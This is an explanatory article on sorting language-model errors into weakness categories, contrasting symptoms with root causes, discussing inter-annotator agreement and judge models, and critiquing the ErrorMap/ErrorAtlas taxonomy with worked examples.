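# Sorting language-model errors into shared weakness categories, and the difficulty of labelling their causes

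## What is a weakness category, and how does it differ from a cause?

Developers measure language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. The result is usually a percentage, which is good enough for ranking models but gives a developer little idea of what to repair. Many research groups and companies therefore also read the wrong answers one at a time, write down what went wrong in each, and sort their notes into named classes of weakness that they can count and compare across models. People usually call this error analysis, and they call the list of classes a taxonomy. The main difficulty is that a short name for an error may be a description of what a reader can see in the answer or a claim about why the model produced it, and is often both.

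In an invented word problem, a jacket costs $80, the shop takes 20% off in a sale, and members get 10% off. The task is to work out what a member pays. The benchmark's reference answer (the answer it treats as correct) is $57.60, because the sale brings the price down to $64 and the member's discount removes another $6.40. A model writes that the sale price is $64, the member's discount is $8, and the member pays $56. The scoring program compares 56 with 57.60 and gives the answer a zero.

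A person reading the wrong answer could suggest three possible causes. The model may have misread the question and taken the member's 10% from the original $80. It may have applied the 10% to $64, as in the reference answer, and made an arithmetic error. Or the question may be at fault, because it never states which price the 10% applies to. The $8 in the model's written working is consistent with all three causes, but each needs a different fix. A calculator would prevent an arithmetic error but not a misreading, because it would correctly return 10% of $80. If the question is at fault, the benchmark needs fixing rather than the model.

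A *failure* is one recorded case in which a scorer marked a model's answer or run as wrong. A *symptom* is a visible error in the output, with no claim about why it occurred, such as a final price of $56 and a discount of $8 where the reference solution has $6.40. A *root cause* is the factor whose removal would have prevented the failure. A *case label* is a reader's short free-text description of one failure, such as "took the second discount from the original price". A *weakness category* is a named and defined class, such as "applies an operation to the wrong quantity", that an analyst forms by merging many case labels. A *weakness library* is a set of these categories that its builders intend for reuse across models, tasks and time.

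The definition of a root cause is stricter than ordinary usage, but more than one thing can still meet it. A clearer question, a stronger model, or an instruction to apply discounts in sequence might each have prevented the $56 answer. Which of these an analyst names depends on what the analyst is prepared to change, and people who work on models tend to look for the fault in the model. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), which covers long runs by AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps), guards against that habit. Its grading instructions classify a broken environment or a wrong grader as a fault outside the model, even when the agent also made a mistake.

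### Four levels of description

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, separate four levels that people often conflate when discussing model errors. The lowest level is failure events, the individual wrong outputs that a benchmark collects. The second is the categories that researchers choose when they group these events. The third is latent failure modes, the underlying clusters that the categories are meant to approximate and that nobody observes directly. The top level is interventions, which engineers can install, such as a Python interpreter, a document retrieval system, or a constrained decoder, which blocks any output that would break a required format.

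Researchers' categories are only a proxy for latent modes, and Arbuzov and colleagues concede that nobody has measured how good a proxy they are. One difficulty is deciding how specific a category should be. An analyst could file the jacket answer under "mathematical error", "percentage error" or "discount taken from the wrong base". All three labels would be accurate if the model did take the discount from the wrong base, and the failure itself doesn't show how specific to be.

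On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, two error types, AssertionError and NameError, make up 86.35% of the failures of 14 models. Arbuzov and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that failures cluster into a few recurring modes. But Python raises an AssertionError whenever a check in a test fails, which on HumanEval generally means that the function returned a wrong value. A misunderstood specification, a loop that stops one step early and a forgotten special case all get this same label, so the clustering may reflect Python's error messages more than the models.

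The choice of grain also feeds into the mathematics. Arbuzov and colleagues postulate that, within one fixed field of use, the number of named failure modes that analysts discover after *T* failures is at most

*A* + σ ln *T*,

up to a ceiling for that field, where *A* and σ are constants. They calibrate σ on published libraries. One of these is ErrorAtlas, which has 17 categories and rests on at least 10,000 or so failures. With *A* set to zero, 17 / ln 10,000 gives σ ≈ 1.85, the value they adopt for planning. If the bound is tight, finding five more modes then takes about e^(5/1.85), or 15 times, as many failures. The 17 is a count of names, however. Had the builders of ErrorAtlas split every category in two, the same failures would have given σ ≈ 3.7, and five more modes would have cost only about four times as many failures. Arbuzov and colleagues are open about this weakness: they call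 1.85 a planning value, and they note that nobody has published a curve of modes discovered against failures sampled for any such taxonomy.

Interventions give indirect evidence about the latent modes. In a method called PAL, the model writes a short program and a Python interpreter does the arithmetic. PAL raised accuracy on GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with awkward numbers, from 20.1% to 61.5%, and the remaining errors were comprehension errors. This is some evidence that arithmetic slips and comprehension errors come from different modes. But the same interpreter also removes errors in unit conversion, counting and date arithmetic, so its success cannot show whether those errors come from one mode or several.

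### Where the method comes from

The practice of reading cases and forming categories from them is much older than language models. It comes from grounded theory, an approach to qualitative social research that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. Researchers using it build concepts up from interviews and observations instead of starting from a hypothesis. In *Grounded Theory Research*, Corbin and Strauss (1990) describe *open coding*, in which the researcher compares incidents and gives each a conceptual label. If a patient reports spreading activities over the morning and resting between shaving and bathing, the researcher might label this "pacing" and later give similar incidents the same label. Pacing, resting and watching one's diet can then be grouped under a broader heading, strategies for controlling an illness.

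In *axial coding*, the researcher relates such a heading to the conditions that gave rise to the behaviour, its context, the actions through which people carried it out, and its consequences, and checks each proposed link against new data. Corbin and Strauss insist on this step, writing that merely grouping concepts under a more abstract name does not make a category.

Glaser rejected axial coding because he thought a ready-made scheme of conditions and consequences forces data to fit it. Kelle (2005), in *"Emergence" vs. "Forcing" of Empirical Data?*, thinks Glaser greatly exaggerated this danger. He also finds a gap in Glaser's alternative, a long list of general terms such as "cause" and "condition" for researchers to draw on. Knowing the word "cause" doesn't tell a researcher which events in a given field are causes. In principle, any two events that vary together could be called cause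 and effect, so the researcher needs a substantive theory of the field to choose among the candidates. Much the same problem arises with model errors. Someone who reads the jacket answer with no theory of how the model handles percentages can still write "because it misread the question", and this explanation will look like a finding even though no theory supports it.

People who build products on language models have borrowed the terms open coding and axial coding, but they use the second more loosely. As Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar teach them, open coding means writing free notes on each *trace*, the full record of an interaction including any tool calls, and axial coding means sorting the notes into groups and counting them. By the 1990 definitions, most of that sorting is still open coding, and this version of axial coding leaves out the search for conditions.

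Strick van Linschoten (2025), in *Error analysis to find failure modes*, took notes on the method as Husain and Shankar taught it that spring. A team without real users first invents about 100 varied queries. To do this, it picks at least three dimensions of use, such as the feature, the type of user and the complexity of the request, generates 50 combinations, discards those that make no sense, and writes queries for the rest. It then runs the queries and reads every record. The number 100 has no derivation; Husain called it a magic number to get people started. Bakshi (2025), in *Standout Ideas from Lesson 2 of the AI Evals Course*, justifies the rough size by saying that 10 or 15 records are too few and that the reader should continue until further records stop revealing new kinds of failure, a point that grounded theorists call saturation. Readers then group their notes, preferably into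 yes-or-no categories, and repeat the process. The definitions shift as they do so, which the teachers regard as a sign of learning.

The amount of hand reading has since fallen. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, revised in September 2026, now ask a person to annotate at least 30 records alone. An AI agent then searches the remaining records, in a working pool of roughly 100, for likely instances of the failures the person described, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. The categories still start with a human reader. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, says to build the taxonomy from human review and not to ask a model to invent one.

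### Recording behaviour or diagnosing causes

Bakshi reports that the teachers advise readers to note each failure without mentioning its cause, and to consider causes later. If a tool returned the wrong information, for example, the speech recogniser may have garbled the request, or the database may hold a bad entry, and a reader could speculate endlessly about that one record. Strick van Linschoten's notes record a stricter view, that error analysis concerns behaviour and patterns and does not need root causes. The time budget in those notes, about an hour for 100 records, also favours leaving causes out, because few people could diagnose a failure in 36 seconds.

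In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng instead defines error analysis as identifying the causes of errors, and he warns against rushing into fixes before finding the causes. Some vendors now promise to automate this work. Chen's *AI Agent Failure Detection and Root Cause Analysis with Strands Evals* describes an Amazon tool that returns causal chains from root causes to downstream symptoms, with recommended fixes.

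The two camps are closer in practice than their definitions suggest. Ng's worked example, in *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2*, is an agent that writes search queries, runs them, picks sources and drafts a report. The developer reads the output of every step and finds which step most often did materially worse than a human would have. If the queries make no sense, the developer knows which step to work on, but does not yet know why the model wrote them. Husain and Shankar tell beginners to note the first failure in a record because upstream errors can cause downstream ones, so their method already involves a judgement about causes.

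I think the behaviour-only rule is worth keeping for a first pass, mainly because a second reader can check the notes.

A reader can check the claim "the discount is $8 where the reference solution has $6.40" against the record, but can't check "misread the question" in the same way, because it is a claim about the cause. Limiting categories to checkable errors makes it harder to choose a fix later. A team with 40 cases of "wrong final price" must decide whether to add a calculator, reword the prompt or correct the benchmark, and the category doesn't show what caused the errors.

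### Separate lists for symptoms and causes

One way out is to record both and keep them apart. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, did this for 705 failures that users of three families of open-source models (DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen) had reported on GitHub, the site where developers share code. They began with 5,302 reports. A keyword search cut these to 2,176, and two rounds of reading by hand left 705 confirmed failures. Two annotators then independently gave each failure a symptom from one list, with 33 entries in four groups, and a root cause from another, with 27 entries in five groups. Crossing the lists gives a table, of which these are some of the rows:

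| Root cause | Crash | Hang | Incorrect output | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible software or system | 149 | 4 | 67 | 9 | 229 |
| Wrong configuration setting | 72 | 4 | 63 | 2 | 141 |
| Distributed computing problem | 42 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 54 |
| Defect in text processing | 10 | 0 | 41 | 0 | 51 |
| Unknown | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All causes | 431 | 19 | 239 | 16 | 705 |

Incompatible software produced every kind of symptom. A mismatched library version could crash the program, freeze it or slow it down. Knowing a failure's symptom group also barely helps in guessing its cause. Always guessing "incompatible software" would be right for 229 of the 705 failures, while guessing the most common cause in each of the four symptom groups would be right for 233. The 33 finer symptoms would presumably help more.

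Yu and colleagues found that 41 of 51 text-processing defects (80%) appeared as incorrect output. But those 41 make up only 17% of the 239 cases of incorrect output, behind both incompatible software and wrong settings. The counts therefore show that these defects usually appear as incorrect output, which is a weaker claim than Yu and colleagues make when they call it a distinctive signature of defects in the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units for the model. Many users who saw garbled or repetitive text, and might well have blamed the model, had an installation problem.

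Causes of this sort are easier to establish than causes in a model's reasoning, chiefly because a developer can remove them and check the result, for example by replacing the library and seeing whether the program still crashes. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) used such repairs to study 385 faults in software for AI agents, listing fault types, symptoms and root causes separately. They drew on closed problem reports, which document the symptom, and the code changes that resolved them, which show where the fault lay and how it was fixed. A code change can hide a symptom without removing its cause, but it is still evidence, and there is no such evidence for the jacket answer. No one knows which part of the model produced the $8, so no one has been able to correct it. Running the model again is a poor substitute, since many models sample their words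 at random and may answer $57.60 the second time with nothing repaired.

Yu and colleagues labelled the cause of 20 failures "unknown", even though they had logs and maintainers' discussions to consult. This label is useful because without it, an annotator must choose a cause for every failure, however weak the evidence.

### Judge models and the measurement of agreement

Tens of thousands of failures are too many to read by hand, so researchers give much of the work to a *judge model*, a language model that grades, explains or categorises another model's output. In *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, the judge receives the full *trajectory* of each failed run (the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and observations), along with any error message and the grader's reasoning. It then assigns one or more categories and gives a brief justification. The taxonomy includes labels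 based on quite different kinds of evidence. Labels for timeouts and exceeded step limits come mainly from explicit signals in the software, whereas "reasoning error" depends on how the judge interprets the trajectory.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) sets stricter rules for its judge, OpenAI's Codex, which writes a structured report on each failed task. The judge must cite a specific file and field for every claim and separate confirmed errors from uncertain or inferred causes. This nominally keeps symptoms distinct from causes, though the judge still decides what counts as confirmed. Yu and colleagues chose not to use a model for labelling, partly because they expected it to force unfamiliar failures into generic categories.

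The usual first check on whether such labels can be trusted, from a person or a model, is how often two annotators agree, but the raw percentage makes the labels look more reliable than they are. Shah and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to pick out genuine fault reports, and it matched their hand labels on 83% of 68 items. About two thirds of the items in their hand-labelled sample were genuine, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored nearly 70%.

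Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The term *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree. The term *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall proportions but handed out labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance level gives 0, and worse than chance gives a negative number. Suppose two annotators sort 100 wrong answers into misreadings and arithmetic slips:

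| | B: misreading | B: slip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: misreading | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A: slip | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two labellers agree on 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 answers, so the observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would say "misreading" in 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of cases and "slip" in 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, so the expected agreement *p*ₑ is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

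In a case where one category dominates, both annotators might label 78 answers "misreading" and 2 "slip", and split on the other 20, ten each way. Raw agreement is still 80%, but each annotator says "misreading" 88% of the time, so *p*ₑ is about 0.79. Kappa is therefore only about 0.05, which means the annotators have shown almost no shared ability to tell a slip from a misreading.

Agreement can be low on questions that look simple. When two annotators for Shah and colleagues first judged which software projects counted as agentic AI, their kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.83 in a second round, after they had reconciled their disagreements and refined the criteria. Yu and colleagues report values above 0.92 for both symptoms and root causes, but their annotators had a written guide and a practice round on 50 failures. They were also reading discussions in which users and maintainers had often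 already worked out the cause, which someone reading a wrong answer to a word problem doesn't have. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that a label is correct, since two people may both write "misreading" beside the $56 answer when the model actually made a mistake calculating 10% of $64.

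## How do single wrong answers become a shared library?

Arbuzov and colleagues took one of their calibration points from ErrorAtlas, a weakness library with 17 categories. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at IBM Research, Stanford and MIT built it. ErrorMap is the procedure, a series of prompts through which a judge model turns wrong answers into a hierarchy of categories. ErrorAtlas is the hierarchy it produced from a broad sample of benchmarks. One model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, does the explaining, merging and sorting. The researchers published their prompts and several complete cases, so a reader can follow a wrong answer from the benchmark to its category.

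### From a wrong answer to a case label

The judge gets the question, the wrong answer and something to compare it with. This can be the reference answer, but that is often a single letter or number with no working shown. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore also give the judge as many as three correct answers to the same question from other models, which are often full worked solutions. For the jacket problem, the judge would see the reference answer, "$57.60", and perhaps three short calculations that take 10% off $64.

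The judge uses this material to list criteria for a right answer, such as a formula, a fact or a step of reasoning. It checks the wrong answer against each criterion and records whether and how well the answer meets it, with a quotation as evidence. It then picks the first major error that led to the wrong result, summarises it in a few sentences and gives it a short title, which is the case label. If the judge finds no error, it leaves these fields blank, which lets it drop an answer that the scorer marked wrong by mistake.

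The instructions for the summary and title require more than a judge can see in the answer. The summary has to concern the model's thinking rather than "technical execution", and the title has to point to a skill. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give "Wrong multiple choice selection" as a title to avoid and "Misinterpretation of concept" as a better one, but the better title is a claim about a cause, whereas the one to avoid describes a symptom that anyone can check. Under these instructions, a judge could hardly write "$8 where the reference has $6.40" for the jacket answer and would have to choose between a misreading and an arithmetic slip. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues prompt the judge for a diagnosis even though they say that the correct answers help it compare outputs "rather than diagnose root causes", and they list as a limitation that an output gives only a partial view of what happened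 inside the model.

The quotations should keep the judge's analysis faithful to the text, but they only partly do. In one published case, DeepSeek-V3 had to choose the later Soviet foreign policy decision best supported by Stalin's reference, in a speech, to Russia's "continual beatings". It chose the launch of Sputnik, but the reference answer is the creation of the Warsaw Pact. DeepSeek-V3's answer discusses the pact as option J, describes it as an alliance to counter NATO, and rejects it. Yet the judge wrote in the evidence field that the model never mentions the pact, and concluded that the model had failed to consider it. The case label, "Misinterpretation of Historical Context Leading to Wrong Policy Choice", may still be fair, but some of the evidence behind it is false. A second model that checked such analyses accepted about 91% of them.

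### One equation and several possible labels

Another published case comes from Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The task is to solve

*a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = 2001

in positive integers. The reference answer has three solutions, (10, 10, 1), (10, 1, 10) and (1, 10, 10), which are the same three numbers in different orders.

Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small Google model from early 2025, correctly ruled out numbers above 12, because 13³ is 2197, and assumed *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* to avoid repeating work. With *a* = 12, the other two cubes must add up to 273, and the model tried every *b* from 6 down to 1 without finding a cube for *c*. With *a* = 11, they must add up to 670, and again it found no solution. With *a* = 10, they must add up to 1001, which is 10³ + 1³. The model then stopped searching and wrote out the solution's three orders, but put only (1, 10, 10) in the final-answer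 box.

The judge drew up six criteria:

| Criterion | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|
| Show that no number exceeds 12 | Correct |
| Assume an order, such as *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* | Correct |
| Try every feasible value of *a* | Partially correct, stops at 10 |
| Find the solution with *a* = 10 | Correct |
| List every order of the three numbers | Partially correct, the box holds only one |
| State that no other solutions exist | Missing |

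The failure had the case label "Incomplete solution set" and was sorted into the category Missing Required Element, which covers answers that omit "mandatory sections, fields, identifiers, or other specified content".

The answer fell short on three of the six criteria, and the label could have been based on any of them. The unfinished search comes first in the answer. The model never tried *b* = 9 or *b* = 8 with *a* = 10, and it never tried *a* = 9. This gap is slightly different from the one the judge recorded. (Lower values of *a* are impossible, because three cubes no larger than 8³ add up to at most 1536.) The untried cases would leave 272, 489 and 543 for *c*³, none of which is a cube. "Unfinished search" would probably go under Counting/Enumeration Error, whose definition includes omitted cases. "No proof that the solutions are complete" fits Incomplete Reasoning, whose definition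 includes missing proof steps. "Gives one solution out of three" fits Missing Required Element, although an analyst might prefer Output Formatting Error if they thought the model had assumed the box had room for only one answer.

The definition of a root cause is more useful here than it was with the jacket. If the model had finished its search, it would have found nothing new and could still have boxed the same triple, and a proof of completeness wouldn't have changed the box either. But if the model had copied all three orders into the box, its answer would have matched the reference. The omission in the box is therefore the best candidate for the root cause, at least if the scorer compared only the final answers. Why the model left out two solutions it had already written down is still unknown.

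The judge's label is broad enough to cover both the search and the box, and its summary doesn't distinguish the incomplete final answer from the missing proof. The resulting category is sensible, but a developer who read only the label might try to improve the model's search, which wouldn't have fixed this answer.

### Labelling the first major error

Under its instructions, the judge should pick an error that came first, was major, and led to the wrong answer. In the equation, these conditions fit different errors, because the early gap in the search did no harm and the harmful omission came last.

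Ashury-Tahan and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that an early mistake often determines what follows. Husain and Shankar give human readers similar advice for the same reason. This is a good argument for long derivations. If a model sets up the wrong equation but solves it correctly, the wrong root it reports isn't a second weakness, and counting it would make the model look worse at solving equations than it is.

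But the rule also hides errors that tend to come late. A model reads the question before it calculates, and it calculates before it picks an option. If an answer contains both a misreading and an unrelated arithmetic slip, the library records only the misreading. The count of calculation errors therefore includes only answers whose first serious error was in a calculation. If a developer fixed half of a model's misreadings, some of those answers would still be wrong because of later arithmetic slips, and the count of calculation errors would rise even though the model calculated no worse.

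*Scheherazade* (2024) tests models on chains of linked mathematics problems. Its hand analysis found only misunderstandings of meaning among GPT-4o's errors, but a wider range of errors from o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The paper suggests that once GPT-4o had misunderstood a problem, it may never have got far enough to make other types of error. If so, o1-preview made more types of error partly because it got further.

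Some analysts appear to divide a failure between categories instead. *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* (2025) sorts 36 wrong answers to earth science questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. GPT-4o has 5.5 perception errors and 3.5 conceptual errors, and the halves suggest that some answers counted towards two categories. Splitting keeps the total right and shows that one label was not enough, but it doesn't show why. A pair of halves could mean that an answer has several real shortfalls, like the equation answer, or that it has one wrong number with several possible explanations, like the jacket answer.

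### From case labels to categories

The prompts that build the categories contain only the case labels and how often each occurs, so the equation example appears there only under the label "Incomplete solution set". The judge's criteria, quotations and summaries stay on file for anyone who wants to look up a particular failure.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues adapted the merging step from TnT-LLM, a text-mining method that Wan and colleagues published in 2024. The judge receives a batch of up to 500 labels and proposes a list of categories, each with a name and a one-sentence description. It then receives a new batch and the current list, rates the list from 0 to 100, suggests changes and returns a revised version. After several rounds, the judge reviews the list a final time without new labels. It then goes through the labels about 50 at a time and assigns each to the single category that fits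 best, or to "Other" if none does. The cycle repeats within each category, using only the labels assigned to it, up to three layers deep.

One published example begins with an answer about John of Brienne, a medieval king of Jerusalem. The answer gave vague, inspirational statements instead of explaining that John gained the title through marriage and a regency. The judge labelled this error "Missing Historical Basis". The label was then sorted into the category "Missing Required Element", then a subcategory for missing contextual details, and finally one for omitted background.

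The prompts set much of a library's form in advance. A list may have at most 25 categories, and although the judge may return fewer, the prompt for the first batch sets 25 as the target. A name has at most five words and a description at most 30. Categories must not overlap. Each name should identify one skill the model failed to show and leave out the subject matter, so "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge" has to become "Factual Error". This lets the same categories apply across subjects, since giving the wrong date and naming the wrong bone are treated as the same weakness. However, the names then omit the subject of the error, which the maker of a medical product would most want to know.

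The figure of 17 therefore depends on the instructions as well as on the models that failed. The list stayed below the cap of 25, but a prompt with a target of 100 would probably have produced a longer one.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also forbid vague categories such as "General", "Unclear" and "Miscellaneous", except for "Hard to Analyze", which the judge may use when a label doesn't clearly map to a skill. This category holds 0.16% of the failures in the finished library. Yu and colleagues had much better evidence and still left 2.8% of their causes as unknown. The lower figure is probably due to the judge having to give every failure a specific label, even when it is unsure, rather than to causes being so much easier to identify from wrong answers alone. By the time the labels are sorted, they contain no record of that uncertainty.

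Forbidding overlap does not prevent it either. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues observed no overlaps among their 17 categories, and the names are distinct, but the levels below them are less orderly. Missing Required Element and Answer Selection Error each contain a class for failures to map a result to an answer option. Inappropriate Refusal, defined as refusing without good reason, has a subcategory for models that failed to refuse when they should have.

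Computation Error is perhaps the most misleading name, because its definition includes "faulty derivations". In one published case, a model had to count the regions into which nine planes divide space. According to the judge, the model got 166 instead of 48 because it wrongly assumed that the planes were in general position, meaning not specially aligned. But *n* planes in general position create (*n*³ + 5*n* + 6)/6 regions, or 130 for nine planes, so this assumption can't explain the 166 by itself. If the assumption was the main mistake, it was a conceptual one, and a developer who saw "computation error" and gave the model a calculator would not have fixed it.

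### What ErrorAtlas contains

To build the library, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues collected answers from 83 models on 35 datasets. Fourteen of the datasets test whether a model can call software functions correctly, eight are medical, four involve tables and four involve writing code. The other five make up HELM Capabilities, a Stanford leaderboard that includes MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH. They left out many tasks in which a model gives a bare answer, because the judge would have nothing to analyse.

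They sampled about 10% of the failures for each pair of model and dataset, which came to 7,049. Models that fail often therefore contribute more cases, as do large or difficult datasets. Where a benchmark awards partial scores, they counted an answer as a failure if it scored below a threshold, apparently about 70% of the maximum (the paper prints "0.7%", which must be a slip). They set the threshold high to avoid missing genuine errors, and relied on the judge to discard most of the acceptable answers that fell below it.

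Building the library took about 7,200 model calls and three hours. Each of the 7,049 failures needed its own call, which left only about 150 for creating the categories and sorting the labels.

These are the ten largest categories, with their shares of the whole sample and their shares on the three exam-style benchmarks alone:

| Weakness category | All 35 datasets | MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH |
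|---|---|---|
| Missing Required Element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Specification Misinterpretation | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical Reasoning Error | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect Identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation Error | 8.5% | 22% |
| Output Formatting Error | 7.7% | under 1% |
| Irrelevant/Extraneous Content | 7.1% | under 1% |
| Factual Error | 5.7% | 3% |
| Incomplete Reasoning | 5.0% | 3% |
| Counting/Enumeration Error | 4.7% | 5% |

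The remaining seven are Answer Selection Error, Naming/Symbol Error, Tool/API Usage Error, Unit Conversion Error, Inappropriate Refusal, False Positive Detection and Error Detection Failure. Together they make up about 15% of the sample. Tool/API Usage Error accounts for only 2.8%, which looks low given that 14 of the 35 datasets test function calls. Some tool errors were probably labelled as other categories, because the definition of Specification Misinterpretation includes wrongly formatted parameters, and Missing Required Element could cover a call that lacks an argument. The function-call datasets may also have contributed few failures.

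The paper's figures for the leftover failures are inconsistent. Its text lists one failure under "Other" and 48 under "Hard to Analyze", but its table gives shares of 0.8% and 0.16% respectively, or about 56 and 11 failures. The table also spreads "Other" across 15 models, which is impossible for a single failure, so the text's count must be wrong or refer to a different run. Either way, the leftovers are few. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also set aside some rare or uninformative categories, and they estimate that the published library covers 95.2% of the failures.

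They highlight Missing Required Element, which they think researchers have neglected. In most of the cases they read, the model hadn't fully answered the question, had left out a requested detail or had ignored a constraint. This is useful to anyone who assumes that wrong answers are mostly failures of reasoning or knowledge. The category's first place in the table is less secure, because the category is very wide, covering both the unlisted solutions of an equation and the biography of a medieval king. Counting partial scores as failures also raises its count, because an answer that earns most of the marks but not all has often left something out.

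### How the shares depend on the mix of benchmarks

On the three exam-style benchmarks, the ranking of error types changes completely. Logical reasoning errors rise from 9% to 35% and computation errors from 8% to 22%, while formatting errors almost vanish, with two cases out of 2,744. This is mostly because the tasks are different. Omni-MATH problems require a mathematical result, and answers don't lose marks for a missing heading.

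The comparison is rough because the two columns are based on different counts. 9.09% of 7,049 failures is about 641 logical reasoning errors, but the table for the three benchmarks alone lists 947, so its figures presumably come from a larger sample. The gap between 9% and 35% is far too big for this to change the conclusion.

The mix of datasets can change how the error categories rank. Suppose that a fifth of the failures in the full sample came from the three exam-style benchmarks. For logical reasoning errors to make up 9.1% of all failures, they would have to make up about 2.6% of failures on the other datasets. If the three benchmarks instead supplied half the failures, logical reasoning errors would rise to about 19% of the total and Missing Required Element would fall from 15.6% to about 13%. Logical reasoning errors would then be the more common of the two, even though the models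 and labels were the same.

The shares in ErrorAtlas therefore describe 35 datasets and the models that did badly on them. They don't estimate how often language models in general make each type of error.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also use the exam-style benchmarks to argue that a model may fail a question designed to test reasoning for reasons other than poor reasoning. They calculate that about 44% of the errors on these benchmarks are only weakly connected with reasoning. The counts give this figure if one excludes Logical Reasoning Error, Incorrect Identification, Specification Misinterpretation and Incomplete Reasoning, and adds up almost everything else. Computation Error, which includes faulty derivations, then makes up half of the 44%. Treating faulty derivations in competition mathematics as reasoning errors would lower the figure, but the general point would stand.

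### Comparison with a hand analysis

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had earlier analysed errors on their own benchmark, *MMLU-Pro*, which has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Expert annotators read 120 randomly chosen errors by GPT-4o, then the strongest model on the test. They attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to a lack of specific knowledge and 12% to calculation. The rest were answers that selected no option (5%), misunderstood questions (4%), text generation problems (2%), mistakes in the benchmark's own annotation (2%) and answer extraction mistakes (1%). Wang and colleagues separated calculation from reasoning because many systems can use a calculator or Python, so developers already have a remedy.

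When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran the full ErrorMap procedure on MMLU-Pro, the judge produced five categories: Factual Error, Incomplete Answer, Logical Reasoning Error, Mathematical Mistake and Prompt Misinterpretation. They report that the distribution of GPT-4o's errors was similar to the experts', except that two of the judge's categories corresponded to a single expert category and none corresponded to "other".

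This is encouraging for an automatic method, but it is a weak test. It compares only overall shares, and two analysts can report the same shares while disagreeing about most individual answers. The experts' sample is also small, at 120 answers. A share of 39% therefore has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so a fairly wide range of distributions would have counted as similar.

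Losing the "other" category matters more than its size suggests, because it held the failures that were not the model's fault. When Wang and colleagues' scoring program can't find an option letter in a model's answer, it picks an option at random, so a model may solve a problem and still be marked wrong. Neither the five categories nor the 17 in ErrorAtlas have a place for such a case or for a wrong reference answer. The judge can leave its fields blank, but then the case drops out of the analysis and nobody counts it against the benchmark. The jacket question, with its unclear second discount, would either drop out this way or be classified as a weakness of the model.

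The experts' figures also differ sharply from those of the fixed library. They blamed a lack of knowledge for 35% of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, while ErrorAtlas classes only 3% of the errors on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH as Factual Error. Some difference was likely, because the ErrorAtlas figure covers many models besides GPT-4o and includes mathematics problems, which leave little room for factual errors. But the category names probably account for much of it. Wang and colleagues gave incorrect financial calculations and misapplied principles of optics as examples of missing knowledge. In ErrorAtlas, the financial calculations would most naturally count as computation errors, and the optics might well count as a logical reasoning error, since that category has a subcategory for misapplied rules. Depending on which categories it used, a team could respond to the same failures by training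 its model on more finance and physics or by giving it a calculator.

### A fixed library or one built for the occasion

A team using ErrorMap can run the whole procedure to get categories that suit its own failures, such as the five for MMLU-Pro. Alternatively, it can have the judge write case labels and sort them straight into the 17 existing categories, which skips the merging.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used the shorter route to compare two Google models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, on HELM Capabilities. Pro's average score was 4.8% higher. The analysis, which needed about 2,000 model calls, showed that Pro made markedly fewer computation errors and fewer errors of incomplete reasoning. They suggest that a customer might pay for Pro when the work involves calculation and use the cheaper Flash when it is mainly writing.

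The advice is plausible, but it is based on differences in the number of errors. A better model makes fewer errors of most kinds, and the biggest drops tend to be in the biggest categories. Computation errors are the second-largest group on three of the five benchmarks in HELM Capabilities, so they would probably have fallen a good deal even if Pro had improved evenly. Evidence that Pro had a particular advantage in calculation would have to include a fall in the share of computation errors as well as their number.

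Still, a comparison like this needs a fixed library. If the judge had built separate categories for each model, it might have produced "Computation Error" for one and "Formula Misapplication" for the other, and the counts would not be comparable. A developer tracking one product from month to month also needs a fixed library, as do two laboratories comparing results. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues add that categories built on one set of data may inherit its biases.

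A custom library suits a team deciding what to fix in its own system. Its category names can be as narrow as the work requires, if the team drops the rule against naming subject matter. Even the five broad categories for MMLU-Pro became more informative when Ashury-Tahan and colleagues broke them down by subject. Factual errors were unusually common in health questions, even more so than in history questions, which is more useful for the maker of a medical assistant to know than the overall share of factual errors.

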